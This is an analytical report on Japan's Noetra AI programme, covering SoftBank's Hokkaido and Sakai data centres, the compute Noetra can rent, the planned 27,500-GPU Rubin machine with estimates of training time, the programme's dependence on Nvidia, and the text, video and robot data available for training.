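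SoftBank is trying to build its Hokkaido data centre at least a year faster, during a building boom. The redevelopment around Sapporo's main station and the extension of the high-speed railway have left Hokkaido short of construction workers, and SoftBank's staff went from one building firm to the next to find contractors. To save time on site, they ordered backup power systems that arrive in containers. In June 2026 SoftBank's president, Junichi Miyakawa, told shareholders that the centre was still under construction (SoftBank, 2026). METI subsidises this project too, and checking that the money is properly spent has added to the staff's workload.

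Even if Tomakomai opens on time, it will probably be too late to help with Noetra's first model, which METI expects by the same date, 31 March 2027. A delay of a few months would do little harm to the models that follow in 2027 and 2028.

### Sakai

SoftBank chose Sakai because it hoped to build there quickly. In June 2024 it signed a memorandum with the electronics maker Sharp on converting part of Sharp's LCD panel factory there into a data centre. SoftBank wanted to take over the land, buildings, power supply and cooling systems. It planned to have a centre of more than 150 MW in full operation in 2025 and to expand it to over 400 MW later (SoftBank, 2024). It then agreed to buy the plant for $676 million (Data Center Dynamics, *SoftBank buys former Sharp factory for $676m to build AI data center*).

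SoftBank now aims to open Sakai with 140 MW in fiscal 2027 (April 2027 to March 2028), at least 15 months later than first planned. It has installed its GPUs on schedule but has been much less reliable with buildings, even at Sakai, which came with its own power supply. The schedule for Tomakomai therefore calls for caution, because SoftBank started there with an empty site.

SoftBank's *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025* (2026) divides the Sakai data centre site into an "AX Factory" for AI and a "GX Factory" that will make zinc-halogen batteries. SoftBank also wants to assemble AI servers there from fiscal 2027 for customers who prefer Japanese-made ones. Some of the batteries will go to SoftBank's AI data centres, according to Capacity's *SoftBank launches battery business to power up AI data centres* (2026). Batteries can even out the demand for electricity, but the site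 still needs a supply of 140 MW. In 2024, SoftBank promised only to consider clean energy for that supply.

The AX Factory is to house computers with a combined speed of 110 exaFLOPS, more than six times that of all SoftBank's present systems together. If this is a 16-bit figure like the others, the Sakai site could repeat Kimi K2's pretraining in less than a day and train the dense model in about a month.

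These numbers closely resemble those for Noetra's planned computer. Both projects need 140 MW. Dividing 110 exaFLOPS by 27,500 GPUs gives exactly 4 petaFLOPS per GPU, a plausible 16-bit speed for the generation after Blackwell. The dates also fit, since Sakai should open by March 2028 and Noetra's computer should start that June. SoftBank may therefore be planning to house Noetra's computer at Sakai.

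SoftBank's statements suggest that these are two separate projects. In May 2026 it listed Sakai among the sites where it would earn money from cloud services, and in August Miyakawa contrasted Noetra's GPUs with the data centres that SoftBank was building for itself. The figures could also match because two customers ordered the same Nvidia design in the same size. Until SoftBank or Noetra names the location, it is safer not to add the two together when counting Japan's future AI computers.

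| System or site | Status | GPUs | Speed (exaFLOPS) | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere system | Running since September 2023 | about 2,000 | 0.7 | – |
| Hopper system | Running since October 2024 | about 4,000 | 4.0 | – |
| CHIE-4 | Running since July 2025 | over 4,000 | 9.0 | – |
| GB200 system, first part | Running since December 2025 | 1,224 | about 3.1 | – |
| Tomakomai, first building | Under construction, due by March 2027 | – | – | 50 |
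| Sakai | In development, due by March 2028 | – | 110 | 140 |
| GB200 system, remainder | Planned, no date | about 2,800 or more | about 7.5 | – |
| Tomakomai, full site | Announced, no date | – | – | over 300 |
| Sakai, expansion | Announced in 2024, no date | – | – | over 400 |

### What Noetra can use before June 2028

At SoftBank's results briefing in August 2026, Miyakawa was asked whether Noetra's plan for buying GPUs was sufficient and how SoftBank would use its own. He said Noetra's 27,500 GPUs would become part of a government-owned computing infrastructure, while SoftBank's data centres and computing platforms would mainly support the company's own services (SoftBank, *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026*, 2026).

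Miyakawa neither offered Noetra SoftBank's existing GPUs nor ruled out doing so. SoftBank rents out GPUs, so Noetra could become an ordinary customer. SoftBank started the GB200 system partly to rent companies dedicated GPUs, which a long training run requires. Other candidates to supply Noetra include SoftBank's rival KDDI, which in 2024 was reportedly planning its own data centre at the Sakai plant.

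Noetra would not need a large part of SoftBank's capacity to train a mixture-of-experts model. At 40% utilisation, about 390 GB200 GPUs could repeat Kimi K2's pretraining in three months. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the top of the range estimated in the previous section, would take about 1,300 GPUs for the same period, slightly more than the GB200 system had when it started.

Noetra could use much more compute over the whole period until June 2028. If it rented 1,000 such GPUs from October 2026 to the end of May 2028, about 600 days, it would have about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, or about 17 times what Kimi K2's pretraining took. Small experiments and reinforcement learning use GPUs less efficiently than pretraining does, but even at 10% utilisation Noetra would have more than four times Kimi K2's pretraining compute for its first models, their experiments and any failed runs.

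Noetra could not train a dense trillion-parameter model on these terms. Training would occupy about 2,300 GPUs for all 600 days, leaving no capacity for experiments, or all of CHIE-4 for more than a year. The model's design therefore largely determines whether Noetra can reach a trillion parameters before it has its own computer.

Noetra may find it harder to get enough GPUs at the right time than the totals suggest. It needs them in one block with fast connections, and the first model is due by the end of March 2027. If preparations last until the start of January, for instance, and the team wants a month for further training after pretraining, it has two months for pretraining and needs about 580 GPUs rather than 390.

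### Sarashina, the GPU cloud and other customers

SB Intuitions was to be the first user of both the Hopper system and CHIE-4, for its Sarashina models. In October 2024 it was aiming for a model with about 390 billion parameters, but the one it built that fiscal year had about 460 billion. It then planned a commercial version with 70 billion, called Sarashina mini. SoftBank said in July 2025 that it would keep training several versions of Sarashina mini to develop larger models.

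Small models can take up a lot of computing time. SoftBank does not say how much data the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on, but if the model is dense and SB Intuitions used 10 trillion tokens, one run took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than Kimi K2's pretraining took, and would have taken about two weeks on CHIE-4.

Miyakawa said in August that SoftBank would assign people who had worked on Sarashina to Noetra, so SoftBank may need fewer GPUs for the model. Their experience of training on SoftBank's machines would save Noetra time if it rented those machines. However, SoftBank has not said it will stop developing Sarashina, and it needs GPUs to run the existing models for customers.

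The GPU cloud competes more directly for the machines that would suit Noetra best. SoftBank opened a test version on 25 May, began using it within its own group and scheduled the commercial launch for October (SoftBank, 2026). Its hardware includes the GB200 system, and several customers can share the machines to train their own models or use existing ones. SoftBank's main selling point is that data and operations stay in Japan, which is also one of Noetra's reasons for building a domestic model.

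In March 2026 SoftBank (2026) wrote that the large data centres behind its GPU cloud would mainly train AI. By August Miyakawa expected them to be used mainly for inference (running finished models) for security services, companies' own AI models and industry-specific AI. A training run occupies a large block of GPUs for a few weeks, but customers who use AI in their daily business need their GPUs all the time. The more of these customers SoftBank signs up, the harder it will be to find a free block for Noetra.

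SoftBank has also given shareholders a forecast that depends on renting out this capacity. *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026* (2026) forecasts that revenue from cloud and AI will grow by 30% a year from 255.8 billion yen in fiscal 2025, adding about 174 billion yen by fiscal 2027. Most of the increase is expected to come from computing platforms and data centres rather than software. The company wants a gross margin of at least 30% in this business, so it would have to make up for any large discount to Noetra elsewhere.

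### Shareholder and supplier

SoftBank is one of the four core companies that together hold a majority of Noetra, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*. If it also rents GPUs to Noetra, it will be both a shareholder in Noetra and one of its suppliers.

Suppose SoftBank owns 15% of Noetra and overcharges it by 100 million yen. SoftBank receives the 100 million as revenue, while its share of Noetra's loss is 15 million. FRONTia further weakens the incentive to bargain because it is commissioned research, which the state orders and pays for in full. If the programme covers the bill, taxpayers pay the extra 100 million and Noetra has no loss to share.

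Noetra's other shareholders have some reason to object. If Noetra overpays for GPUs, it will have less money for engineers and data. It could also ask several providers for offers. SoftBank can point out that few companies in Japan have run thousands of GPUs for years, and that some of Noetra's engineers already know SoftBank's systems.

The conflict should shrink once Noetra has its own computer. The Next Web concluded from Nvidia's announcement in July that Noetra was setting up the facility itself, rather than the government buying the hardware. Miyakawa, who heads one of Noetra's main shareholders, said more recently, in August, that the government will own the infrastructure. If he is right, Noetra will no longer need to rent most of its GPUs. SoftBank could still earn money by housing the machine or assembling its servers, and its plans for Sakai would allow for both.

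SoftBank can also profit from Noetra without supplying anything. Once Noetra releases its weights within Japan, SoftBank can run the models on its own GPUs and adapt them for customers. Two of the services Miyakawa listed in August, AI for particular industries and models for individual companies, match the layers that METI wants others to build on top of Noetra's model. This gives SoftBank a good reason to help Noetra finish early, even if it could earn more by using the GPUs elsewhere.

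The same overlap gives manufacturers that have invested in Noetra a reason for caution. If Noetra trained on their factory data in one of SoftBank's data centres, the data would be stored on machines run by a company that sells AI services to their competitors.

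## The planned computer with 27,500 Nvidia GPUs

Noetra's own computer (the Rubin machine) could train a dense trillion-parameter model in eight or nine days. A mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K2 would need only a tenth of the machine for about two days. The machine's size therefore makes more sense for years of experiments, training on video, and use by other organisations than for training a single trillion-parameter model. Construction should start in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. Noetra has not named the site, the contractor or the power supplier.

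### From one GPU to 382 racks

The plan calls for 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera CPUs, which are general-purpose processors that prepare data and coordinate the GPUs. Nvidia sells them together in a rack called NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The computer would need 382 racks, according to a calculation in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*. Those racks would hold 27,504 GPUs, so the official number is slightly rounded.

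A trillion-parameter model is too big to train on one GPU but just about fits in one rack. Training needs roughly 16 terabytes of memory. A Rubin GPU has 0.288 terabytes and a rack has 20.7, so a rack would have less than 5 terabytes left for intermediate results.

Splitting a model over 72 chips only works if they can exchange data quickly, especially in a mixture of experts. Nine switches in each rack connect every GPU to every other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Nvidia's datasheet from June 2026 lists 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU over these links, while the company's current specification lists 3. Data travel between racks over an Ethernet network called Spectrum-X at less than a sixth of that speed.

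Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a rack. In a simple arrangement, each rack holds a complete copy of the model and works on different data. At the end of a training step, each rack has its own proposed corrections to the parameters. The racks exchange these and apply the average, so that all copies stay identical. Only this exchange has to cross the slower Ethernet network.

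### How long a training run would take

The time for a run follows from a simple formula:

time = FLOP / (number of GPUs × speed per GPU × utilisation)

Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed of a Blackwell GPU but more than quadruples the speed of a Rubin GPU, from 4 to 17.5 petaFLOPS in Nvidia's specification. The choice of format therefore matters much more for the planned computer than for SoftBank's existing systems.

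With 8-bit numbers and 35% utilisation, the machine would perform 27,500 × (17.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35, or about 1.7 × 10²⁰, FLOP per second. At that rate, training the dense model, which needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take 8.2 days. It would take 8.7 days using the slightly higher compute projection by Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Number format | Speed per GPU (petaFLOPS) | Whole machine (exaFLOPS) | Dense model (days) | Mixture of experts like Kimi K2 (hours) |
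|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 | 110 | 36 | 22 |
| 8-bit | 17.5 | 481 | 8.2 | 5 |
| 4-bit | 35 | 963 | 4.1 | 2.5 |

A real run would probably fall between the first two rows. Developers usually keep the steps most sensitive to rounding errors in 16 bits, and Rubin runs these more slowly than 8-bit steps. If a tenth of the operations stay in 16 bits, the 8-bit run takes 11 days, a third longer than if all of them used 8 bits. At 20% utilisation, which is realistic for a new team, the pure 8-bit run takes 14 days.

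A rough check comes from IDC, which puts the Rubin machine's theoretical 8-bit performance at no less than 30 times that of ABCI 3.0, the computer AIST runs for AI research. ABCI 3.0 has about 6,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, each capable of about 2 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. That is around 12 exaFLOPS in total, so IDC's minimum for the Rubin machine is about 360 exaFLOPS. Nvidia's specification implies a factor of 40, which is consistent with that minimum. Even at 360 exaFLOPS, the dense run would take only 11 days.

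The five-hour estimate for the mixture of experts is unrealistic for a different reason. After each step, every rack has to send about 4 terabytes of corrections and averages, assuming 2 bytes per parameter and a common method of averaging. This takes more than a quarter of a second at the network's full speed. If a step covers 60 million tokens, the full machine finishes the arithmetic in 0.07 seconds, so most of the GPUs would be idle most of the time. Ten racks would need 2.7 seconds for the same arithmetic and could send the data while computing. The dense model needs about 30 times as much arithmetic per token, so it could keep the whole machine busy.

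Noetra would therefore do better to train a model like Kimi K2 on a few dozen racks. Training on 38 racks, a tenth of the machine, would take about two days. A single rack could in principle do it in 79 days, if the engineers could work within the little memory left over.

### What could fill the machine

The Rubin machine would be available for 34 months, from June 2028 to the end of the programme in March 2031. In that time it could train the dense model about 125 times, but Noetra has promised only a handful of models.

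Noetra's machine is big enough to train a model ten times the size of the one in the April reports, though Noetra has announced no such plan. In its datasheet, Nvidia advertises the hardware with a projection for training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month. If 4% of those parameters were active, about the highest share among the large Chinese models, the run would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the formula, Noetra's machine would need less than 17 days.

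Video fits Noetra's purpose better. Training a model of Kimi K2's size on 100 million hours of video at one frame per second would take little more than a day if attention required no computation, but 16 days if the model used ordinary attention on an hour of video at a time. At ten frames per second, which a robot may well need, the range is roughly 12 to 160 days, provided each input stays the same length in tokens. A few runs near the upper end would use much of the 34 months. They would also need far more video than the 10,000 hours that Turing planned to use for its driving model.

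Office use would take up very little of the computer's capacity. Generating text uses GPUs inefficiently, but even at 5% utilisation the computer could process about 32 trillion tokens a day with a model like Kimi K2. A million office workers using 50,000 tokens each per day would need 0.05 trillion.

The most plausible explanation is that many teams will share the machine. Nvidia writes that it will give "organizations across Japan" access to an advanced AI environment, and SoftBank's president, Junichi Miyakawa, calls it part of government-owned infrastructure. Noetra also plans to work with 13 research institutions, including Cambridge and Oxford, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). A research group with ten racks could repeat Kimi K2's pretraining in about eight days, and the machine has room for 38 such groups at once.

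South Korea is building on a similar scale. Nvidia (2026) announced that it and the internet company NAVER plan to expand a data centre at Sejong from 55 megawatts (MW) to 200 MW by 2028. Several customers will share that facility, but Noetra has not yet said who besides its own engineers will be able to use the Rubin machine, or on what terms.

The Japanese machine may also grow. Its 140 MW is 5.1 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and everything else on the site. Nvidia's specification for a configuration called MaxLPS fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into 100 MW, or 2.5 kilowatts each. At that density, 140 MW could power 56,000 GPUs, about twice as many as Noetra plans. The difference could be room for expansion, but it could equally mean that Noetra wants to run the GPUs at higher power or that the two figures cover different parts of the site.

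### Site, builder and owner

Sakai, in Osaka Prefecture, is the most likely site. 台灣產經新聞網, a Taiwanese news service, reported on 17 July that the GPUs would go there, but gave no source. Neither Noetra's announcement nor Nvidia's gives a location.

There is also some indirect evidence that the computer will be at Sakai. The 110 exaFLOPS that SoftBank plans for its data centre there would match 27,500 GPUs at 4 petaFLOPS each, which is exactly the 16-bit speed Nvidia specifies for Rubin. Noetra's schedule also allows only 14 months for construction, which is more believable for fitting out an existing building, such as the former Sharp factory at Sakai, than for building a new one.

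This still isn't confirmation. SoftBank has described its own data centres and Noetra's GPUs separately, and a journalist could easily confuse the projects at Sakai. The telecoms company KDDI also has a data centre there and will install its own Rubin servers in fiscal 2027, according to クラウド Watch's *KDDI、大阪堺データセンターの推論環境にAIモデルを拡充、2027年度には「NVIDIA HGX Rubin NVL8」を導入* (2026). KDDI's servers hold eight GPUs each and run finished models, so they have no obvious connection with the Rubin machine.

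Noetra said it will build the data centre itself, according to *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026), but it has not named a contractor. Several of its investors could do part of the work, though investing does not guarantee them a contract. Kajima is a large construction company, Daiwa House builds and develops property, and Daikin makes cooling equipment.

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles many of Nvidia's servers, may supply the racks. *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone* (Tu, 2026) called it a likely infrastructure partner on 2 July. Foxconn is the parent of Sharp, which has invested in Noetra. *Sharp opens orders for Foxconn-built Nvidia AI servers* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Sharp began taking orders in Japan for Foxconn's Nvidia-based servers on 15 September and plans to sell them in fiscal 2027.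 Noetra would probably have to buy its racks in that fiscal year or soon after. However, Sharp has not named Noetra as a customer and is also targeting the wider Japanese market.

It is still unclear whether the state or Noetra will own the machine. *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* says Japan will buy the GPUs, which fits Miyakawa's account but not The Next Web's. Both accounts could be right, because the state could pay for and own a computer that Noetra builds and operates. Ownership matters most if the programme ends early or Noetra fails. If the state owned the machine, it could hand it to AIST or another operator, but if Noetra owned it, the company's creditors might have a claim on it.

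Noetra has not announced a power supplier either. At full load, 140 MW comes to 1.2 terawatt-hours a year. Noetra's only public link to a power company is through one of its investors, JERA, a large Japanese power generator. Cooling should be less of a problem than power. Nvidia's datasheet specifies liquid cooling with water of up to 45°C, which is warmer than the outside air even in an Osaka summer, so the site may need little refrigeration.

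### A late start

The Rubin machine is due to open 26 months after the first reports of Noetra's founding and less than three years before the programme ends. If it opens on time, Noetra will have ten months to use it before the March 2029 deadline for the model that handles text, images, video and audio. Noetra will spend some of that time testing the machine and moving software and data from rented computers.

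Noetra could have bought the same GPUs earlier if it had a building ready for them. Nvidia (2026) announced on 31 May 2026 that Rubin was moving into full production, and racks are already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and other cloud companies. Nvidia has said that a successor rack with Rubin Ultra GPUs would follow by 2027. Noetra's machine will therefore open with a GPU model that is two years old and no longer Nvidia's best, but other customers will already have found the hardware's early faults.

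Construction delays are the main risk to the opening date. Nvidia says in its datasheet that the new racks are 18 times as fast to assemble and service as Blackwell's, but that won't help if the power connection or the cooling is late. SoftBank's own centre at Sakai is at least 15 months behind its first schedule. A one-year delay would push the Rubin machine's opening past the March 2029 deadline, and Noetra would have to build the whole second-stage model on rented GPUs. Noetra would still have 22 months of computing left, enough for about 80 dense runs, so the delay would harm the schedule rather than the total amount of computation.

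Opening the machine in stages would avoid most of the damage. Nvidia writes that it will support trillion-parameter training "as the AI factory expands", which Tom's Hardware reads as a hint that the racks will arrive in phases. The first 38 racks could train a model like Kimi K2 in two days or the dense model in 83 days.

The funding schedule is more awkward. Noetra's first contract period ends in March 2028, and The Next Web reports that only the first two years of funding are fixed. The reviewers who decide on the next budget will therefore have to judge Noetra by models trained on rented GPUs, when the machine is almost finished but unused. They may find it hard to stop the project then, even if the models are poor.

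### Dependence on Nvidia

Nvidia supplies the GPUs, the CPUs, the links inside the racks, the network between them and the reference design for the data centre. The Next Web objects that Japan has handed the entire stack to one American vendor, reducing sovereignty to owning the models while renting the chips. IDC thinks it is too simple to criticise the plan for depending on a single vendor. In its view, Japan gives up sovereignty over computing but seeks to keep ownership of the companies' field data and the models built from it.

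IDC's distinction works well for finished models. If the United States cut off GPU supplies in 2030, Noetra's weights would still be in Japan. Companies could keep running them on the GPUs they already had or convert them for other chips, so the production line that Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, worries about would not stop.

Developing the next model would be harder. The Rubin machine would keep working for some time, but Noetra would lose access to spare parts, software updates and newer GPUs. A cut-off before June 2028 would be much worse, because there would be no machine. Japan wants a new or improved model every year, so it needs a continuing supply of hardware as well as ownership of the models it has already trained.

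Buying from a second supplier would not solve this, because the main alternatives for training at this scale, AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are also American. Japan's next flagship supercomputer, FugakuNEXT, will not be purely domestic either. The research institute RIKEN is developing it with Fujitsu and Nvidia for around 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Japan can therefore hardly avoid using American hardware during the programme.

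The companies also depend on Nvidia's technology to protect their data. Nvidia's datasheet describes a system that protects data while the chips process it and provides cryptographic proof that the protection is active. This could reassure a manufacturer that does not want the machine's operator, or a competitor using the same machine, to see its factory data, but the manufacturer would have to trust Nvidia's hardware instead.

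An embargo on an ally is unlikely. Japan is more likely to become dependent because its companies prefer Nvidia's models to Noetra's. Nvidia has its own open models, including Cosmos, which models the physical world, and GR00T, for robots, and plans to offer them alongside Noetra's weights. In the week of Noetra's launch, the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, all investors in Noetra, committed to building on both, IDC reports. If Nvidia's models satisfy them, Japan will own a foundation model that its robot makers have little reason to use. To win them over, Noetra will probably need data that Nvidia doesn't have, above all from Japanese factories.

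## The data the model needs and who holds them

Noetra can find enough text for a trillion-parameter model, although only a small part of it will be Japanese. Records of physical work are much scarcer. Companies hold most of them, often as trade secrets. Noetra's 44 investors will probably share routine records and withhold those that give them a competitive advantage.

### Text for the reasoning model

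Pretraining a trillion-parameter model takes roughly 15 to 20 trillion tokens. The National Institute of Informatics planned a dataset for its GENIAC model that was half Japanese. The Japanese half, just under 0.7 trillion tokens, would cover less than 5% of such a run. The total supply of usable Japanese text must be larger, since this was only what one institute expected to collect, but three times the institute's amount would still cover only 10 to 14%.

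Books could not make up the shortfall, because at 100,000 tokens per book, 15 trillion tokens would take 150 million Japanese books, more than any library in the world owns. Noetra could train on the same text several times, but a model learns less from each repetition, and four passes over the institute's Japanese text would come to only 2.7 trillion tokens.

Most of the text therefore has to be in other languages or synthetic. Much of what a model learns from foreign text is also useful in Japanese. Computer programs and mathematical proofs are much the same in every language, and a model that has learned physics from English can explain it in Japanese if it has seen enough Japanese to connect the two. SKT collected 8.5 trillion tokens for A.X K2, although Korean has fewer speakers than Japanese. But foreign text can't supply knowledge that people have written down mainly in Japanese, such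 as local building rules or the habits of Japanese offices.

Synthetic text can add to the Japanese part of the training data. Another model translates foreign documents into Japanese or rewords scarce Japanese ones. Large volumes are feasible, judging by K2-Horizon's 10 trillion synthetic tokens. But the new model also learns the mistakes of the model that wrote the text.

The state holds some of the Japanese text that is not on the open web. The Digital Agency's *We conducted research on the conversion of government information* describes work since fiscal 2024 on turning official information into training data. A million government documents of 10,000 tokens each would add only 0.01 trillion tokens, so they would be more useful for accuracy on Japanese law and administration than for volume.

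Companies hold more data, though it isn't always useful. METI's *経済産業省のAI政策のご紹介* (2026), a briefing on the ministry's AI policy, lists a project in which the online flea market Mercari trains a model on transaction logs for more than 4 billion items. If each log were 200 tokens long, the total would be 0.8 trillion tokens, more than all the Japanese text in the institute's plan. But a model won't learn much logic from descriptions of second-hand goods.

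### Images, video and sound

Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. If Noetra devoted a third of a training run that size to video, it would need about 5.4 million hours of footage, sampled at one frame per second. Video platforms hold far more than that, so getting permission to use the footage is harder than finding enough of it.

ABCI's *データの倫理問題を根本解決する視覚言語基盤モデル構築* describes an AIST project that ended in March 2026 and dealt with copyright, personal information and bias in images from the web. The researchers trained models partly on artificial images and developed a method for judging which of these were useful. Training on artificial images reduces the need for web images but doesn't remove it, because the model that generates the artificial ones must first learn from real pictures.

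Private video collections are smaller and more specialised. The security company Asilla has 8 million security-camera recordings of unusual events, according to NEDO's *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発*. Asilla is using them to build its own model on Alibaba's open Qwen3.5. Other owners of good data may well do the same, because a free foreign model lets them start now and keep their recordings to themselves.

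Recordings of the sounds of work are harder to find than speech. The housekeeping company Bears plans to record its staff in customers' homes, partly so that AI can learn to recognise a pot boiling over or a person falling.

### What the web lacks

METI bases its case for a domestic model on the data that physical AI needs. It argues that language models from abroad learned mostly from the web, which has plenty of text and a growing amount of sound and images. Physical AI also has to take in and predict properties such as heat and wear, and the web has too little data on them. A video of a worker plugging in a cable, for instance, shows the hand but not how hard the fingers press. Japanese factories have high-quality records of such physical properties, and METI concludes that Japan needs a model that can learn from these records without putting the data at risk.

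In its July briefing, METI also says that field data make up 60% of all data in circulation worldwide, but it cites no source. Volume is also a poor guide to value, since a machine that runs normally for a year produces nearly identical readings throughout.

METI is right that robot data are scarce. 堂前 (2026), in *ロボット基盤モデルへの取組み*, estimates that real-world robot data fall about 100,000 years short of the text and images on the internet. The target for Japan's largest shared collection of robot recordings is 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

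However, useful robot models need much less data than the whole internet holds. NVIDIA says it needs thousands of hours of video for the later training of its robot models and tens of thousands of hours of driving for its self-driving model. 堂前 describes how AIST researchers adapted an existing robot model to follow spoken-language instructions using 1,100 recorded attempts, about six hours in all. These figures apply to a single kind of machine or to a model already trained on a lot of other data. Nobody has established how many hours a general model for factories, homes and vehicles would need.

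METI's conclusion that the model must be Japanese is harder to defend. Machines heat up and wear out in other countries too, and NVIDIA has released thousands of hours of multicamera video for anyone to train on. Japan has an advantage only if its records are better or more varied than foreign ones and their owners let Noetra use them.

### What the state is collecting

On 14 May 2026 METI announced nine one-year projects to make industrial data "AI-Ready", or usable by AI (*Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data*, 2026). The projects develop methods and test them on real data. Stockmark is building software that interviews experienced workers about things they know but have never written down. Fairy Devices splits inspection rounds into small steps so a model can learn how a worker reached a result. Flywheel is developing a measure of how ready a company's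 data are. Hutzper is developing a connection that lets AI read factory data without changes to existing systems. Hitachi and four smaller companies are working on similar problems, some involving design drawings or chemical compounds.

The ministry's announcement gives no budget for the nine projects. The roughly 20 billion yen in NEDO's *公募説明会* (2026) is for robot models that steer cars, drones and ships, not for this work.

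Nine other GENIAC projects collect the data themselves. NEDO's summaries of these projects, starting with *実家庭におけるロボット動作データの自律的拡大に向けたデータエコシステムの研究開発*, give data volumes but no budgets.

| Lead organisation | Data | Planned volume |
|---|---|---|
| AI Robot Association (AIRoA) | Movements of household robots | 7,000 hours in homes, 6,000 in mock-ups |
| Bears | What housekeepers see, hear and say | 10,125 hours |
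| STATION Ai, a startup centre | Factory workers' view and hand positions, with matching robot data | 10,000 hours |
| Kawasaki Heavy Industries, with Yaskawa and Fanuc | Touch, images and robot movements | 5,000 hours |
| ELEMENTS | Drawings and fault reports; skilled workers at work | 10,000 documents, 1,500 hours |
| DMG Mori, a machine-tool maker | Machine condition, processing and quality | 100 terabytes from 1,000 machines |
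| Komatsu | Production plans and results | 300 gigabytes from 600 machines |
| Hosei University | Three-dimensional maps and inspection records | All of Japan at about 1 metre; 500 documents |
| Kobe University | Surgical robot logs and video | To reach 1,000 operations after the project |

The projects that report their recordings in hours have almost 40,000 hours in total. At one frame per second, this is about 36 billion tokens, or 0.2% of what Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. Even at ten frames per second, it would be little more than 2%. The recordings could teach a model how people and robots handle objects, but Noetra will have to find nearly all of its training video elsewhere.

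AIRoA has by far the largest collection of robot data in the group. NEDO commissioned it to build a data platform for robot models, as Chiang reported in *Japan's NEDO commissions AIRoA to build data platform for robot foundation models*. The target is 100,000 hours of data from at least 35 robots, according to METI's *AIを用いた汎用ロボット開発加速に向けた学習向けのロボット動作データセットの構築およびロボット基盤モデルへの応用可能性への検証についての調査*, which compares it with the 10,000 hours used to train π0, an American robot model. AIRoA already has 80,000 hours, but NEDO counts only 18,000 as cleaned, so its lead over π0 is smaller than the target suggests.

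Collecting the full 100,000 hours with 35 robots takes about a year of eight-hour days. Matching the amount of text Kimi K2 was trained on would take about 17 million hours of robot video at one frame per second, or nearly 6,000 robots working the same schedule for a year.

Much of the data in any collection is unusable. Kawasaki, Yaskawa and Fanuc expect to record 18,000 hours to get their 5,000 usable hours, because touch data are hard to handle and the methods are new. They estimate that usually only about 40% of even ordinary robot data can be used.

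NEDO requires AIRoA and Bears to supply their data to FRONTia, and STATION Ai guarantees that it will do so. AIRoA also plans to publish its household data on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, where Nvidia and Noetra's other competitors can download them. It will also publish its own robot model, with a first test version due around June 2027, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*. AIRoA's work should help Japanese robotics as a whole, but it won't give Noetra data that others lack.

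Exclusive data are more likely to come from companies that sell robots. Atom, which is developing a humanoid robot, aims for 150,000 usable hours of robot data and 200 robots by September 2029, according to NEDO's *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発*. If it succeeds, Atom alone will have more data than AIRoA's whole target. It plans to publish only part of the data from its five-fingered hands.

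Noetra and the data projects have only just begun to work together. Twenty-two GENIAC companies presented their work to Noetra and AIST at a workshop on 17 July 2026 (GENIAC, 2026). Daisuke Okanohara of Noetra called the workshop their first opportunity to talk with one another. Most of the data should still arrive in time for the second-stage model, which is due by March 2029, because the projects last only one or two years.

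### A model that makes data for others

NEDO set a goal of having a model by March 2029 that generates training data, so that other companies can start on physical AI while Noetra works on its third stage. A company building a warehouse robot, for instance, could use the model to generate thousands of scenes with different boxes, lighting and obstacles.

ELEMENTS plans something similar on a small scale. It will have about 12,000 items after removing confidential content and wants to expand them to 36,000 with a world model, a model that predicts how a scene changes. The added items would show new viewpoints, backgrounds and rare situations, but any information in them about how materials behave would still come from the original 12,000 or from the world model's earlier training.

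This limits what synthetic data can do for physical AI. A model trained only on video may generate a convincing film of a robot hand lifting a wet glass and still get the friction wrong. The error shows up when a real robot drops the glass. METI seems aware of the problem. At the July workshop, METI official Toshikazu Okuya outlined a plan to work with GENIAC to build datasets on friction and touch.

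Hosei University's project will create 100,000 artificial scenes of sewers and similar places, where collecting real data is dangerous and expensive. It has a rare numerical target for the resulting loss in quality. A model trained on these scenes should perform at least 70% as well as one trained on real data. That would be useful for a sewer robot that otherwise had almost no data, but probably not good enough for a machine that works next to people.

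METI will measure success by whether, by fiscal 2030, at least 80% of the state-supported companies working on physical AI build on Noetra's model or train on its synthetic data. According to NEDO, companies that receive grants for robot models already have to follow METI's and NEDO's instructions, where necessary, on which base models they use and which models generate their synthetic data. A high share could therefore reflect grant conditions as much as the quality of Noetra's model.

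### Whether the investors will share

In NVIDIA's launch announcement, Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, called computing, data and basic technology "challenges no single company can solve alone." IDC says the project will work only if the 44 investors contribute their field data, but doubts that they will. Each investor's data are confidential and set it apart from its competitors. IDC argues that before investors put their data alongside a rival's, they need rules on where Noetra stores the data, who can see them and how Noetra protects them.

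Three of the investors are already pooling data with rivals. Kawasaki, Yaskawa and Fanuc together have about 70% of the Japanese robot market, and their GENIAC project records tasks such as gathering parts into kits, gripping soft objects and plugging in connectors. Every robot maker has to solve these tasks, so none of the three loses much of an advantage by sharing the recordings.

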